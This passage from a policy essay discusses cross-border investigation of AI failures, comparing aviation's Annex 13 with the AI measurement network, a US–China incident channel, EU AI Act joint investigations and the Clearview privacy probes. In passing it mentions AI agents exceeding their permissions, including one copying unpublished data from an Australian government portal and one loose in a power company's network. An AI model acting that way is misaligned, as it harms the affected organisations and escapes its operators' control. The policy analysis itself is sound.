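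### Where the comparison fails

When an aircraft crashes on land, the wreckage and flight recorders are usually in the country that leads the investigation. This gives even a poor country some influence over a large manufacturer. Ethiopia, for example, held the recorders and could decide who would read them. After an AI failure, the developer has most of the evidence, so the duty to share information would matter much more. But the annex requires a government to share only what is "available to it". To share a developer's logs, the United States would first need an agency that could obtain them.

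There is no equivalent treaty for AI, and one would be harder to negotiate. Most governments accept Annex 13 partly because their own airlines and citizens may be involved in a crash abroad. The United States is home to many of the leading AI developers, so it would probably receive more requests for evidence than it made. Still, American officials worry about foreign models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If one of those models caused a disaster in the United States, American investigators would want its training records.

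Aircraft certification also helps investigators. A manufacturer must convince a regulator that its design is safe before an airline can carry passengers in it, and this process produces safety assessments like those the NTSB examined. AI developers run many tests, but countries have not agreed on what developers must prove or which records they must keep. Foreign investigators would therefore have to ask for documents without knowing whether they existed.

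Countries would also need to agree on which AI failures to investigate. Under Annex 13, an accident usually means that someone has died or been seriously injured, or that the aircraft is seriously damaged or missing. The Medicare breach would not meet any similar test. The annex covers near-disasters with an attached list of examples, and an AI agreement could do the same. The list might start with an agent that enters another organisation's computers without permission.

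Unlike an aircraft crash, which happens in one place, an AI agent's failure can harm people in thirty countries in one afternoon. If each country investigated its own part, the developer might receive thirty requests for the same logs, and the reports might contradict one another.

Under Annex 13, if a crash cannot be placed in any country's territory, such as one on the high seas, the country that registered the aircraft leads the investigation. An AI version of this rule would probably give the lead to the developer's home country, which has the strongest interest in protecting the company. It would be better if the victims' countries chose one of themselves or a regional body to lead, and the rest sent representatives. They would need to choose in advance, because the company might delete its logs before a dispute over the lead was settled.

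The hardest problem is that a government may treat a frontier model as a security asset. The Chicago Convention partly avoids this by excluding military, customs and police aircraft. A similar exclusion for AI could be far too wide, because a developer may sell the same model to an army and to hospitals.

The US government is very unlikely to let Chinese investigators examine how an American company trains its models. In the week that Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent called America's technological lead its best defence. The US might accept Australian or British investigators, especially if they read the logs and watched tests on the company's premises without taking the weights away. A first agreement among allies therefore seems more realistic than a global treaty, although it would not help investigate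 an incident between the United States and China.

### The network of government institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It described its members as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name reflects its focus on measuring and evaluating models, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

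*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, by the AI Security Institute, Britain's member of the network, reports that the members have since met in Seoul and published guidance on best practice. This is useful preparation for an investigation, because Australian and American experts who already agreed on how to test an agent would have less to argue about after it broke into a computer system. But the network exchanges methods, so evidence about a particular failure would have to come from a member government with its own legal powers or from a company that agreed to cooperate. The network also does not include China.

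### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. The next round of talks is due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

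On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent emphasised the agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. It is unclear whether the incident channel was working by then.

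Experts interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA differed on what would trigger an alert between the US and China. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggested that an alert might follow if an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). An American agent copied unpublished statistics from a government portal in Australia. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not have.

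Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, the officials on either side might have no information to share.

A working channel could still keep an incident from escalating. If a Chinese power company found an American agent in its network, Beijing might take the intrusion for an attack by the US government. A quick call from Washington explaining that a company had lost control of a test and had now stopped it might persuade Beijing to wait. But Beijing would have to take Washington's word for it, because the announced plan provides for alerts but gives neither side the right to examine the other's logs.

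### Joint investigations that already happen

The EU's AI Act allows national authorities and the European Commission to conduct joint investigations of high-risk AI systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states. They can use the legal powers the Act gives them, but the arrangement covers only the EU and is meant to check whether companies obey the Act.

In 2020 the British and Australian privacy commissioners opened a joint investigation of Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. They gathered evidence together but made separate decisions under their own laws. In 2021 the Australian commissioner ordered Clearview to stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it had. The British commissioner fined the company £7.5 million in 2022.

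| Arrangement | Who takes part | Can it collect evidence about an AI failure? |
|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government institutes from nine countries and the EU | No, it exchanges testing methods |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | No, the plan is to exchange alerts |
| Joint investigations under the EU AI Act | National authorities and the European Commission | Yes, about high-risk systems in the EU |
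| Joint privacy investigations | Regulators that agree to cooperate | Yes, under each country's own privacy law |

Australia and Britain could use the same approach for an AI failure that harmed people in both countries, without waiting for a treaty. They could send the developer one agreed list of questions and share a team of experts, provided their laws let them exchange what they received. The developer would also find it harder to give them different accounts. But working together would not give them power over a company in California if neither country already had it. Clearview argued that British law did not apply to it, and its challenge to the fine was still in the courts more than three years later.
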